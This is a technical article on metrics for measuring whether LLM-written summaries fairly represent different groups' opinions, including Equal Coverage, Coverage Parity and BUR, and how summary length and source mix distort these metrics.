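Suppose a kettle has eight positive reviews with a coverage of 0.30 and two negative ones with a coverage of 0.10. The overall coverage is 0.26, the gaps are 0.04 and 0.16, and the Equal Coverage score is 0.10. If there were five reviews on each side, the overall coverage would be 0.20, but the score would still be 0.10. With two groups, the score is always half the difference between their coverages, so it doesn't depend on group size by design, whereas word matching does when the groups share words. A summariser can still behave differently when the mix changes.

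The companion score, *Coverage Parity*, works on a whole dataset. For every document, one subtracts the overall coverage in its own summary from the document's coverage, and then averages these differences over all the documents in a group. If $m_k$ is that average for group $k$,

$$\text{Coverage Parity} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m_k|$$

The sign of $m_k$ shows whether the group gets too much or too little. Suppose a second kettle also has eight positive and two negative reviews, but its summary covers the negative ones better, 0.30 to 0.10. Both kettles' summaries score 0.10 on Equal Coverage, but Coverage Parity for the pair is zero because the differences cancel. GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews scored 0.079 on Equal Coverage and 0.020 on Coverage Parity, which suggests that much of the imbalance in individual summaries cancelled out across products.

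Raw Equal Coverage values are hard to compare between datasets. Li and colleagues estimated each dataset's possible range by selecting source sentences that made Equal Coverage as low or as high as possible. The range was 0.017 to 0.251 on Amazon reviews and 0.003 to 0.072 on SemEval, a set of tweets for or against subjects such as climate change. GPT-4 scored 0.029 on SemEval, less than half its Amazon score. But relative to the possible range, it was less fair on the tweets, where its score was 38% of the way up the range, compared with 26% on Amazon.

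Equal Coverage and share-based scores measure different things. When Li and colleagues scored summaries with both, the rankings were almost unrelated on most datasets. For GPT-3.5 on Amazon, the correlation was −0.03. Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, was the fairest of 13 models by Equal Coverage, while GPT-3.5 was the fairest by shares. A claim that one model is fairer than another therefore means little unless the measure is specified.

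### Classifying the summary or tracing speakers

Some researchers classify the summary itself instead of comparing it with the source texts. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, had 13 models summarise groups of news articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They ran a political-leaning classifier on the summaries. To measure ratio fairness, they treated the classifier's confidence in each label as that side's share of the summary and calculated how far these shares were from each side's share of the source articles.

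Using a classifier's confidence to measure each group's share is quick and works on any summary, but confidence is not a proportion. A classifier can be 70% confident that a summary leans left without 70% of the content coming from left-leaning outlets. The source labels also come from ratings of whole outlets, while the summary labels come from the wording, so a plain factual sentence from a left-leaning newspaper counts as left in the source but may count as centre in the summary. Huang and colleagues report that models consistently underrepresented centrist views, but a classifier that seldom chose the centre label would produce the same result. Running the classifier on the source articles too would help to separate these explanations.

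The choice of measure also changed which models looked best. Meta's Llama 3 family led on ratio fairness, while Google's Gemma 3 family was better at retaining the people, places and organisations named in the articles.

Another problem with similarity scores, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, is that a summary can turn a speaker's opposition into support and still score well if the rest of the content matches. For parliamentary debates, they extract everything the summary attributes to a given speaker and compare it with the speech, which lets them distinguish a speaker whom the summary omits from one whom it misreports. This suits debates, where summaries name people, but it would not help with a phrase like "some reviewers".

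*REFER* (2025), a study of prompts meant to make opinion summaries fairer, combines earlier methods. It uses GPT-4o-mini to split each summary into single-opinion statements, then calculates BUR, UER and SOF. Splitting the summaries deals with sentences that mix two groups' opinions, but not with a single opinion that both groups hold.

### Checking the measures against people

Zhang and colleagues began their own checks with extreme cases. For 100 Claritin inputs, they replaced the summary with five tweets copied from the source, either all by men or matching the input's mix of men and women. All three attribution methods scored the all-male version clearly worse. Word matching penalised it least, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to words that both men and women used, the same problem as in the arithmetic above. Any usable measure should pass this test, which is much easier than the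 real task because copied tweets keep their wording and each comes from one author.

Four annotators also split real summaries into facts and identified which group's text supported each one. The sample was small, with 20 inputs from Claritin, 20 from Yelp and 10 from the debates. On Claritin, the shares calculated with BARTScore correlated with the annotators' shares at about 0.91.

This high correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Zhang and colleagues chose the softmax temperature of 0.1 because it gave good agreement with these annotations, so 0.91 measures how well they could fit this sample, and agreement on new summaries might be lower. The figure also covers only one of the three methods in the average. In the worksheet they reproduce, the annotators gave half of each shared fact to each gender. With an 80/20 source, this equal split made the proportional summary fail and the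 lopsided one pass. If the human annotations and the automatic measure share this distortion, agreement between them cannot reveal it.

The annotators' results also depended on how they judged fairness, first by counting facts and then by giving each summary an overall rating. On Claritin, 82% of GPT-3.5's summaries were unfair by the count and 45% by the overall rating, which made it the worst of four models by the first method and the best by the second. For an older GPT model's Yelp summaries, the unfair share rose from 15% by the count to 65% by the rating. There may be no single human judgement of fairness for an automatic score to match.

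The 17-to-8 result in favour of Equal Coverage has a related problem. Li and colleagues had the crowdworkers list the unique opinions and told them to rate a summary as leaning towards whichever side had the higher percentage of its opinions mentioned. This is also a coverage standard, although Equal Coverage gives more weight to an opinion that many reviews share. The result is therefore better evidence that the program implements Li and colleagues' definition than that people prefer that definition.

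They also report that in 95% of 5,000 groups of summaries, Coverage Parity identified the side that human raters thought was overrepresented, while SOF did so in 5%. These groups are repeated random samples from the same 25 summaries, so the test is much smaller than it sounds.

Errors in the entailment model can also distort Equal Coverage. Li and colleagues could not measure the model's accuracy on reviews or tweets because they lacked suitable test data. With chunks of 100 words, it found a source document for 88% of GPT-3.5's summary sentences and 79% of those by the smallest Llama 2. The summariser may have invented some of the remaining sentences, but Li and colleagues assume that such errors are rare. If so, most of the misses are the entailment model's errors. If it misses one group's phrasing more often, perhaps because that group uses more slang or sarcasm, the summary will appear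 to cover that group less than it does.

They therefore repeated the scoring with two other entailment models and checked whether the summarisers came out in the same order. On Amazon reviews they mostly did, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.95 for Equal Coverage. On the SemEval tweets the correlations were only 0.47 to 0.58. For Coverage Parity on MITweet, a set of political tweets, the original model's ranking had a correlation of −0.127 with one replacement's and 0.006 with the other's. The order there was arbitrary, which the table of scores alone does not show. All 13 summarisers scored between 0.003 and 0.007, so there was hardly any difference to rank.

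A sounder way to validate a measure is to build summaries whose correct scores are known in advance. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, did this for summaries of one political side's position. Annotators marked the most important passages in 50 sets of articles, and a language model rewrote them as key points. The researchers then composed 370 summaries with different selections of those points, adding some from the opposing side and some with their meaning reversed. The true coverage of each summary is the fraction of the key points it includes.

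| Measure | Correlation with true coverage | How often it picked the better of two summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Language model rating coverage from 1 to 5 | 0.707 | 74% |
| BERTScore | 0.527 | 82% |
| ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score | 0.473 | 78% |
| SummaC, based on entailment | 0.028 | 49% |

The language model that did the rating had the highest correlation, even though it was small, with seven billion parameters. BERTScore was better at choosing between two summaries of the same articles. SummaC did no better than chance, which raises some doubt about Equal Coverage, because Li and colleagues based their use of entailment partly on SummaC. The result doesn't directly refute Equal Coverage, though. SummaC checks whether the source supports what a summary includes, and a summary can be fully supported while leaving out most of the key points. Equal Coverage compares how much different groups'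 documents support the same summary, which Ri and colleagues did not test.

Other options include judge models trained on human ratings, like the one in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, and FairSummEval, a 2026 metric for summaries of text from different social groups. FairSummEval outperformed earlier fairness metrics in its developer's experiments, but given the history of the other measures, an independent test would be useful.

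An auditor could use the method of Ri and colleagues on a council's own consultation responses. A few dozen summaries composed by hand, some proportional and some with a known group's share cut in half, would be enough to test whether a measure can tell the two kinds apart. It would help to include pairs of groups that agree on most things, because word matching and the softmax are most likely to make mistakes with them.

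## How summary length changes the scores

Short summaries would score badly even if an auditor attributed every content unit to the right group. A summary with three units can give a group no content, a third, two thirds or all of it, and often none of these shares is close to the group's share of the source. Longer summaries allow finer divisions, and chance imbalances tend to even out in them. So two models that write summaries of different lengths can get different scores even when neither favours any group.

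### What chance alone produces

The table illustrates this effect with figures calculated for a neutral summariser, not published results. The calculations assume that each unit comes from exactly one group, that the summariser draws units independently, and that a group's chance of supplying a unit equals its source share. As in the BUR test, a summary fails if either group gets less than 0.8 times its source share.

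| Content units in the summary | Failure rate, 50/50 source | Failure rate, 80/20 source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 49.7% |
| 20 | 26.3% | 44.4% |
| 50 | 11.9% | 19.3% |
| 100 | 3.5% | 12.9% |

Take five units and the 80/20 source. The minority needs at least 16% of the summary and the majority at least 64%, so the summary passes only if exactly one of the five units comes from the minority. That unit could be in any of five positions, so the probability is

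$$5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

and the summary fails 59% of the time. In 33% of cases the minority is missing altogether. In the other 26% it gets two or more units, and the majority is the group that falls short. With the 50/50 source, each side needs 40%, so a split of three to two passes. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of five units, 20 split this way, which leaves 37.5% failing.

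Between the lengths in the table, the failure rate sometimes rises. With a 50/50 source it is 37.5% at five units and 73% at eight, because at eight units only an exact four-four split passes. A model that writes five units and one that writes eight could therefore have very different BURs for purely arithmetical reasons. UER has no threshold, and with the same source its average never rises as the summary gets longer. It is 25 percentage points at one unit, 12.5 at three, 9.4 at five and 6.2 at ten.

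A neutral summariser fails much more often when there are more groups. If five groups each wrote a fifth of the source, a five-unit summary would pass only with one unit from each, and a neutral summariser would fail 96% of the time. A ten-unit summary would need exactly two units from each, and the summariser would fail 99% of the time. This is one reason to be wary of high failure rates on Amazon reviews, where the groups are the five possible star ratings, although few sets of eight reviews are spread evenly over all five.

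Short summaries can also make a real bias hard to detect. If a model halves the minority's chances, a group with 20% of the source has only a 10% chance of supplying each unit. At five units, this model's failure rate is 67%, barely above the 59% for a neutral model. At twenty units, its rate is 87%, compared with 44% for the neutral model. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the bias), an auditor using BUR would need about 280 five-unit summaries to distinguish the two models, but only about ten twenty-unit summaries.

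Length distorts measures like BUR and UER because they count every deviation as a fault before averaging. Averaging the minority's share over the summaries avoids this. A neutral summariser's average share equals the source share at every length, because summaries with too much of a group offset those with too little. This method would also need far fewer summaries, about 20 with five units each.

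The calculation leaves out opinions that groups share, and their effect is hard to predict. In a five-unit summary of a 50/50 source, the failure rate rises from 37.5% to 62.5% if one unit belongs to both sides and counts half for each, but falls to 25% if two units do. The calculation also assumes independent draws, whereas real summarisers avoid repeating themselves. If eight reviewers, four on each side, make one point each and the summary includes five different points, the failure rate is only 14%.

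Word-based measures make the effect of length even harder to judge, because units differ in length and groups use many of the same words. A one-unit summary always fails under the calculation, but with word matching that counts shared words in full for both groups, one drawn entirely from men's tweets would pass if two thirds of its words also appeared in women's tweets.

The calculation applies most directly to the fact counts made by Zhang and colleagues' annotators, which rated 82% of GPT-3.5's Claritin summaries unfair. The one worksheet the study reproduces has eight facts. If eight is typical, a neutral summariser would produce an unfair summary about 73% of the time from a 50/50 source and 71% from an 80/20 one. The sample has only 20 inputs, so 82% is not clearly worse than chance.

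### GPT-3.5 at one, three and five sentences

Zhang and colleagues tested length directly by asking GPT-3.5 to summarize the Claritin tweets in one, three or five sentences. They compared these summaries with ones of uncontrolled length, scoring the fairness of each by word matching. Three-sentence summaries scored best and one-sentence summaries worst. They conclude that a medium length works best, and that balancing the content is harder with too few or too many sentences.

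Chance is a good explanation for the poor result at one sentence. Summary sentences in this field tend to contain about two facts each. The chair summary has seven units in four sentences, and an example in Li and colleagues' study has nine facts in four. One, three and five sentences therefore correspond to roughly two, six and ten units. Because counts vary between summaries, the neutral failure rate is averaged here over neighbouring lengths. For a 50/50 source, the average is 83% for one to three units, 51% for five to seven and 47% for nine to eleven. If only chance were at work, the failure rate would therefore fall a lot from one sentence to three and only a little from three to five.

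It doesn't predict that five-sentence summaries should score worse than three-sentence ones, so something else probably changed, possibly the quality of the writing. Annotators rated a sample of 20 Claritin summaries at each setting from one to five for readability and coherence, and marked whether each contained a factual error.

| Length | Readability and fluency | Coherence | Share with a factual error |
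|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 4.65 | 4.75 | 0.70 |
| Three sentences | 4.60 | 4.60 | 0.55 |
| Uncontrolled | 4.40 | 4.30 | 0.40 |
| Five sentences | 2.90 | 3.70 | 0.60 |

Readability fell from 4.60 to 2.90, far more than two extra sentences should cause. The two summaries of uncontrolled length that Zhang and colleagues print have two and three sentences, so five may have been more than this early model could write well about a handful of tweets. If it padded the summary with repetition or invented material, the extra words would reveal little about the balance of opinion, but word matching would still have assigned any that appeared in the tweets.

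The difference between three and five sentences may also be partly noise. If the test used all 1,350 Claritin inputs, a failure rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and the study reports no significance test for length. The study recommends medium length based on one model from 2023, one dataset and the attribution method most affected by shared words. An auditor shouldn't assume that three sentences is the fairest length for a current model, which can write a readable summary of several hundred words.

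### Random sentences as a baseline

Li and colleagues created a real neutral summariser by assembling summaries at random, and the table shows its Equal Coverage scores beside those of the models. They capped the length of the random summaries and asked the language models for about 50 words on reviews and tweets and about 100 on news, so length varied much less than it would have with an open-ended request.

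| Dataset | Random sentences | GPT-4 | Range over 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.062 | 0.079 | 0.068–0.088 |
| MITweet, political tweets | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.043–0.048 |
| Article Bias, political news | 0.078 | 0.088 | 0.078–0.127 |
| SemEval, tweets for or against a target | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.025–0.034 |
| News Stance, articles for or against a claim | 0.018 | 0.118 | 0.112–0.142 |

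As on Amazon, random selection accounts for most of GPT-4's score on Article Bias. The difference between the two scores can't be attributed to unfairness alone, because copied sentences and model-written sentences differ in more than how their content was selected.

Equal Coverage depends on how many documents support each statement. A sentence copied from one tweet is usually too specific for any other tweet to support it, so it can change a group's coverage only slightly. If a summary copies three tweets at random from fifteen that favor a target and fifteen that oppose it, and each copied tweet covers only itself, the average Equal Coverage score is about 0.017, close to the 0.013 that Li and colleagues measured on SemEval.

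If each of the three sentences instead stated a general opinion shared by six of the fifteen tweets on its side, every gap would be six times as large and the average score would rise to 0.10, even though the side would still be chosen at random. The random baseline is therefore low partly because each copied sentence reflects only one tweet. By the same arithmetic, a neutral summariser that wrote five facts, each supported by two or three tweets on one side, would score about 0.029, as GPT-4 did. Chance could therefore account for GPT-4's whole score on this dataset, even though that score is more than twice the random baseline.

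News Stance has another problem, which is that the models were given a focus that the random baseline lacked. Because the articles contain much else, Li and colleagues told the models to focus on information for or against the claim. One example concerns a report that the singer Robert Plant tore up a contract for a Led Zeppelin reunion. An article supporting the claim and one disputing it both mention a plan for 35 concerts in three cities. A random summary could easily include that plan, which would count equally for both sides. A model that followed its instructions would be more likely to report that Plant's publicist called the story rubbish, which only the articles disputing the claim would support.

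Chance is still unlikely to explain all of GPT-4's imbalance on News Stance. If the imbalances went in random directions, they would mostly cancel out over the 300 sets of articles, and a rough calculation suggests that Coverage Parity should be below 0.01. Li and colleagues measured 0.033, with articles against the claim overrepresented. This suggests a consistent lean, but it does not show whether the model responded to the articles' stance or to something correlated with it, such as clearer writing.

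A fairer baseline would use statements of the same kind as the model's. An auditor could split every source text into single facts with the same tool that splits the summaries, merge facts that mean the same thing, and draw from the merged list at random. Each fact's chance of being drawn should be proportional to the number of people who mention it. The drawn facts would then be about as general as the model's, if the merging step joins "comfy for long drives" and "comfortable on journeys" as readily as a summariser would.

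### Length differences between the systems compared

Researchers who evaluate summaries have long known that length affects scores. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a 2021 study of book summaries, notes that raters may systematically prefer longer summaries if they value information over concision. Its raters therefore judged how well each summary used its own length, as though a 100-token summary had a limit of 100 tokens. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found two news summarisers with very similar scores on ROUGE, the standard word-overlap measure, although one's summaries were about 40% longer. It recommends reporting length as a separate aspect of quality.

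*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) reports that most versions of BARTScore tend to give longer summaries higher scores when they compare a summary with its source. This matters less for Zhang and colleagues' use of BARTScore. Their softmax depends only on the difference between the groups' scores, so length would distort the shares only if it raised one group's score more than the other's.

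Recent fairness studies often leave length uncontrolled. Huang and colleagues, for example, asked 13 models for a "comprehensive summary" and limited the length only to between 100 and 512 tokens. Google's smallest Gemma 3 model wrote about 250 to 260 words on average, and Meta's Llama 3 8B wrote about 400. The upper limit is around 400 English words, so it may have cut off some of the longest summaries.

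One of the study's measures of equal fairness labels each summary sentence as left, centre or right, then calculates the percentage-point gap between the most and least common labels. Chance produces a gap even in a summary with no lean. If the three labels were equally likely and sentences averaged 25 words, the average gap would be about 31 points in a 250-word summary and about 24 in a 400-word summary. This seven-point difference is substantial relative to the measured gaps, which ranged from 48 to 61 points across the 13 models.

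The small Gemma model's shorter summaries should give it a larger gap by chance, yet its measured gap was 54 points and Llama's was 59, so correcting for length would widen the difference between the two models. Length could equally well have exaggerated a difference, and readers can't tell which happened without knowing the summary lengths. Huang and colleagues do report average lengths, and suggest that length may explain why some models mention fewer of the people and places in the source.

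Ri and colleagues also report summary lengths and compression ratios alongside their scores, so readers can see that PINE, one of the methods they compared, tended to produce shorter summaries than the others. This brevity may have contributed to its results.

Length can also distort comparisons between human and model summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human summaries were shorter relative to the source on all five datasets. The paper did not measure fairness to groups, but this difference in length would put human writers at a disadvantage on BUR or UER. Zhang and colleagues found by word matching that human-written summaries of reviews failed more often than GPT-3.5's, but they did not match the two for length, so length may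 explain part of the difference.

### The length of the source and of each group's texts

A study of summary length can easily measure the effects of two other kinds of length by accident. The first is the length of the source text. If the units of a summary are drawn independently, source length has no effect, and a neutral five-unit summary fails as often with a thousand reviews as with a hundred. In practice, a model may write more when it has more to summarise, or overlook material in a long input.

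Zhang and colleagues' evidence on source length is mixed. They state that results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 vary significantly with source length, but in their more detailed analysis of the Claritin tweets, they found no significant difference between inputs with different numbers of tweets. They also conclude from Claude Instant's high failure rate on full transcripts that fairness is harder to maintain with long inputs. But the other models received only short segments, so both the model and the source differed. A full transcript may also include more speakers than a segment, leaving less room for each in a summary of ordinary length, so even a neutral summariser would probably have done worse on full transcripts.

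*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 newer models, which can handle much larger sources, on 10 to 300 opinions at a time. The average quality score rose as the number of opinions increased to about 100, then levelled off. The prompt didn't set a summary length, so the improvement might reflect longer summaries, a better ability to find common themes, or both. The score also combines four qualities, including neutrality and usefulness to policymakers, so it doesn't measure fairness between groups.

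The study's comparison of unusual opinions with random groups is more informative because it uses the same summary for everyone, whatever its length. The contrast held when the study extended the comparison to all ten topics, with an average gap of 0.036 for unusual opinions and 0.001 for random groups. Summary length may affect the size of the gap for unusual opinions, but it can't explain why random groups have almost none.

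Huang and colleagues divided their news inputs into groups of under 1,200 words, 1,200 to 2,500 words, and over 2,500 words. For most models, factual consistency declined somewhat with the longest inputs. They measured the effect of input length only on summary quality, so it remains unclear whether longer inputs also made the summaries less fair.

The second kind is the length of each group's texts, which affects any source share counted in tokens. Suppose four happy kettle buyers write 20 words each and four unhappy ones write 60 each. The unhappy buyers are half of the reviewers but wrote 75% of the source text. A summary split evenly between the two groups fails the 80% test, because the unhappy buyers need at least 60% of it (80% of 75%). If each review counted equally, the same summary would be proportional.

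Equal Coverage gives every document the same weight, but document length still has some effect, because only the best-matching passage in a document counts and a longer document has more passages to choose from. In Li and colleagues' News Stance data, articles average 240 words and the two sides differ by 35. In the Amazon data, the average is 40 words and the difference is six. These differences are modest, but an auditor of a public consultation may find much larger ones if, say, campaign groups send long submissions and residents write two lines. The right weighting depends on whether the summary is meant to represent people or arguments, so it is best to decide that before scoring.

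### Comparing models at the same length

A sound comparison fixes the number of content units, since one 100-word summary can contain six facts and another twelve. The auditor can ask each model for a given number of separate points, split the output into units and compare summaries whose actual counts match. Testing at five, ten and twenty units would show how scores change with length. Summaries at each model's default length are also worth including, because most users will see those.

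Shortening long summaries by cutting off the end is a poor substitute. The chair summary lists five points of praise and then two criticisms, so cutting it to five units would remove all the criticism. Keeping only summaries that are already the right length is safer. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of language models as judges of summaries, controls length by keeping only items whose human-written summary has 95 to 105 words. In a fairness audit, however, filtering on the length of the model's own output could discard the most divided topics, if the model writes most about those. The auditor should therefore check that the discarded and remaining inputs have a similar mix of groups.

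Each summary then needs a neutral baseline with the same number of units, the same groups and the same source shares. For two groups and clear attribution, the calculation behind the table is enough. For shared opinions or a word-based measure, a better baseline comes from assembling random summaries from a list of merged facts and scoring them with the measure used for the models. A second baseline, the best score possible at that length, is also helpful. With three units and an evenly split source, every summary fails the 80% test, so comparisons at that length are meaningless.

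Subtracting a baseline of this kind has good support in statistics. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common measures of the gaps between groups overstate them, because sampling noise makes groups look different even when they aren't. One of these measures, the mean absolute deviation, has the same form as Equal Coverage. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) describes a related small-sample bias in the classification measures behind disparate impact.

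The correction is simplest for squared gaps. Slides in the *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) give the general method, which is to take the observed variance between groups and subtract the average variance due to sampling. For a summary with $n$ units, a group with source share $x$ and summary share $y$, the same idea gives

$$\text{excess} = \text{average of } (y - x)^2 - \frac{x(1-x)}{n}$$

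Suppose a model writes ten-unit summaries of evenly divided reviews, and the squared gap averages 0.040. Chance alone would produce 0.5 × 0.5 / 10, or 0.025, which leaves an excess of 0.015. The correction reduces the typical gap from 20 percentage points to about 12. The slides replace negative results with zero, as is conventional. Keeping them is more informative in an audit, because a negative excess means the model balances its summaries better than random selection would.

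Subtracting a baseline from BUR is cruder. In the earlier example, halving the minority's chances in every summary raised BUR only from the neutral 59% to 67%, so the 8-point difference is not the share of summaries that were treated unfairly. Comparing BUR across summary lengths is more informative. A neutral summariser's BUR generally falls as summaries get longer, but in the example with halved chances it rises from 67% at five units to 96% at a hundred. If a model's BUR falls with length much as the neutral one does, length probably explains most of its bad score. If the two diverge, the auditor has reason to vary the source mix and test whether the model underrepresents one particular group or whichever group is small.

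The baseline helps test whether the model is biased, but a reader of one summary may want to know whether a group was left out. In a five-unit summary, a neutral summariser omits a group that makes up a fifth of the source about one time in three. Those residents still go unrepresented, even though the omission is due to chance. A longer summary lowers the risk to 11% at ten units and about 1% at twenty.

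## How the mix of perspectives in the source changes the scores

Zhang and colleagues varied both the number of tweets in the Claritin inputs and the proportion written by men. The number made no significant difference, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced more unfair summaries when the proportion written by men was above or below half.

They also conclude that GPT-4 handles uneven inputs better than GPT-3.5, but the difference is small and is weak evidence for that conclusion. By word matching, the method they used for most of their analyses, the two models failed on 50.8% and 51.1% of the 1,350 inputs, a difference of about four summaries.

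A neutral summariser would also score worse on uneven sources. Under the 80% test, a group that makes up half of the source can lose ten percentage points of its share before the summary fails, but a group that makes up a fifth can lose only four. The table gives the neutral summariser's failure rate, calculated as in the earlier chance table and averaged over summaries of five to ten units.

| Split of the source | Neutral failure rate |
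|---|---|
| 50/50 | 52% |
| 60/40 | 55% |
| 70/30 | 59% |
| 80/20 | 57% |
| 90/10 | 55% |

Chance therefore predicts the direction of the Claritin result, though only a rise of three to seven points at these lengths. (The rate dips again for very uneven sources because a small group's share also varies less from one summary to the next.)

Word matching could produce a much larger rise. In the earlier example, a proportional summary of an 80/20 source failed because 60 of its 100 words counted in full for both groups. With the same overlap, the majority would get 52.5% of the count on a 60/40 source, where the pass mark is 48%, and 55% on a 70/30 source, where the pass mark is 56%. The same faithful summariser would therefore pass on the 60/40 source and fail on the 70/30 source, where the majority would appear underrepresented.

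The Claritin breakdown is weak evidence that the models neglected whichever gender had the smaller share of the source, because it counts failures without identifying which gender was underrepresented in the summaries. If it was usually the larger group, the measure is probably the cause.

### Reviews where praise or complaints dominate

Li and colleagues reported whether summaries underrepresented negative or positive reviews. They grouped their sets of eight Amazon reviews by majority sentiment, then calculated how far the coverage of negative and positive reviews departed from the average coverage in each group.

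With Llama 2 70B, where negative reviews dominated the source, they scored 0.023 above average and positive reviews scored 0.034 below. Where positive reviews dominated, they scored 0.012 above average and negative reviews scored 0.049 below. With GPT-3.5, negative reviews scored above average in both cases, by 0.040 where they dominated and by 0.019 where positive reviews did.

In each kind of set, the lead of negative reviews is the negative figure minus the positive one. The average of the two leads roughly estimates the model's lean towards negative reviews, and half the difference between them estimates the advantage of being the larger side.

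| Model | Lead where negative reviews dominate | Lead where positive reviews dominate | Lean towards negative | Advantage of being larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.057 | −0.061 | −0.002 | 0.059 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.075 | −0.018 | 0.029 | 0.047 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.103 | −0.043 | 0.030 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.118 | −0.016 | 0.051 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.118 | −0.009 | 0.055 | 0.064 |
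| GPT-3.5 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 0.065 | 0.043 |

All six models covered the larger side better, by fairly similar amounts. They differed much more in how strongly they leaned toward one side. Llama 2 70B had practically no lean, while GPT-3.5's was strong enough to outweigh the advantage of being the larger side.

The last column is not quite a measure of majority amplification, because a neutral summariser can also give the larger side an advantage. Suppose a kettle has six positive reviews and two negative ones, and each opinion appears in half of the reviews on its side. A neutral summariser takes three quarters of its points from the positive side, so an average point covers 37.5% of the positive reviews (half of three quarters) and 12.5% of the negative ones. The larger side gets three times the coverage, even though each side's share of the summary matches its share of the source on average.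 A lean is harder to explain this way, provided the two kinds of set are equally lopsided and equally repetitive.

The mix mattered less on the other datasets. Between the different kinds of Amazon set, the coverage of a given sentiment shifted by up to 0.056 to 0.087, depending on the model. The largest shifts were 0.027 to 0.062 on political news and 0.021 or less on both sets of tweets, where the possible range of scores is also narrower. (The published shifts for News Stance are identical to those for the MITweet tweets for all 13 models, which looks like a copying error.)

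### How a test set can name the wrong group

A dataset-wide average such as Coverage Parity depends on how often each side dominates. The next table applies Llama 2 70B's figures to three imaginary test sets of 100 products. Each product has six reviews from the dominant side and two from the other.

| Products where positive reviews dominate | Products where negative reviews dominate | Average for negative reviews | Average for positive reviews |
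|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | −0.031 | +0.010 |
| 50 | 50 | +0.005 | +0.001 |
| 10 | 90 | +0.020 | −0.023 |

An auditor using the first test set would report that the model favours positive reviews, and one using the third would report the reverse, even though the model behaves identically in both. Since most shop reviews are positive, a random sample of products would probably resemble the first row. GPT-3.5 would appear to favour negative reviews in all three test sets, because it covered them better in both kinds of set.

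Li and colleagues address this with stratified sampling. They sorted the document sets by dominant group and drew equal numbers from each category, 300 per dataset in total. This prevents either side from appearing favoured merely because it was the majority more often.

The balanced average hides the advantage of being the larger group. Llama 2 70B was the fairest of the 13 models on Coverage Parity across the five datasets, but on Amazon, at least, its good score is partly due to two opposite imbalances that cancelled out. An auditor who wants to know how minorities fare needs the results for each category as well as the balanced average.

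In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026) use "stratified sampling" differently, to mean giving the model a small subset of reviews with the same proportions as the full collection. This saves money, and they argue that it also counters models' tendency to overweight majority views. But an 80/20 collection yields an 80/20 subset, so the majority is still there for a model to overweight. Their simplest method also rounds each category's quota to a whole number. In a subset of 20 reviews, a category with 2% of the collection has a quota of 0.4, which rounds to zero, so the model would never see it.

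### Deleting one side's reviews

Widely disliked products may differ from popular ones in other ways, such as how specific their reviews are, so sorting existing reviews by sentiment may not isolate the effect of the mix. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the mix of positive and negative reviews for the same item.

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, varied the mix of positive and negative film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. For films with mixed reviews, they deleted 10% of the positive ones, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, while keeping all the negative ones. Then they did the same with the negative reviews. A separate model scored the sentiment of each resulting summary.

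If summaries matched their sources exactly, their sentiment would rise one for one with the share of positive reviews, a slope of 1. DeYoung and colleagues found a slope of about 1 for human-written summaries, but the sentiment of the models' summaries generally changed too little, shifting substantially only when the reviews changed a lot.

They also report R², the proportion of variation in summary sentiment that the source mix accounts for. The table compares R² for original and altered sets of reviews.

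| Model | R², original reviews | R², altered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.457 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.551 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.572 |
| QT, which copies sentences | 0.592 | 0.634 |
| T5-Small | 0.441 | 0.447 |

R² fell for only eight of the 15 models and rose slightly for the other seven. DeYoung and colleagues describe a substantial drop in performance, which is true of GPT-4.

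Memorisation may explain GPT-4's drop, as DeYoung and colleagues suggest. The prompt gave the film's title, and GPT-4's training data probably included text about many of these films. If that text described a film as a hit, GPT-4's summary may still be positive after researchers have deleted the praise from the source. The drop would then have little to do with how the model weighs opinions. Memorisation would matter much less in summaries of a consultation on a new local plan. Repeating the experiment with the titles and names removed would help to test this explanation.

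A summariser that exaggerates the majority can also have a low slope, which would normally suggest that it responds too little to the source mix. DeYoung and colleagues observed that the models' summaries tended to jump between low and high sentiment and to respond little to smaller shifts. Suppose a summariser reports only the majority view and leaves out every minority, and a scorer gives its favourable summaries 0.75 and its unfavourable ones 0.25. If the source mixes are spread evenly from all negative to all positive, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of only 0.75.

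They ran a similar test on medical evidence. From 139 systematic reviews with conflicting trials, they removed trials to reverse the overall conclusion about whether a treatment had a significant effect. GPT-4's summaries matched the correct conclusion for 53% of the altered reviews, compared with 64% of the unaltered ones. The software used to identify the summaries' conclusions was unreliable, since it matched the true result for only 69% of the human-written summaries.

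### Amplified majorities

The usual evidence for amplification comes from Lei, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*. For each of 200 Amazon products, they scored every sentence of the source and the summary for how likely it was to be positive, then compared the average scores. They report that models tended to exaggerate the prevailing sentiment, mostly by being too positive, while human summaries stayed closer to the source.

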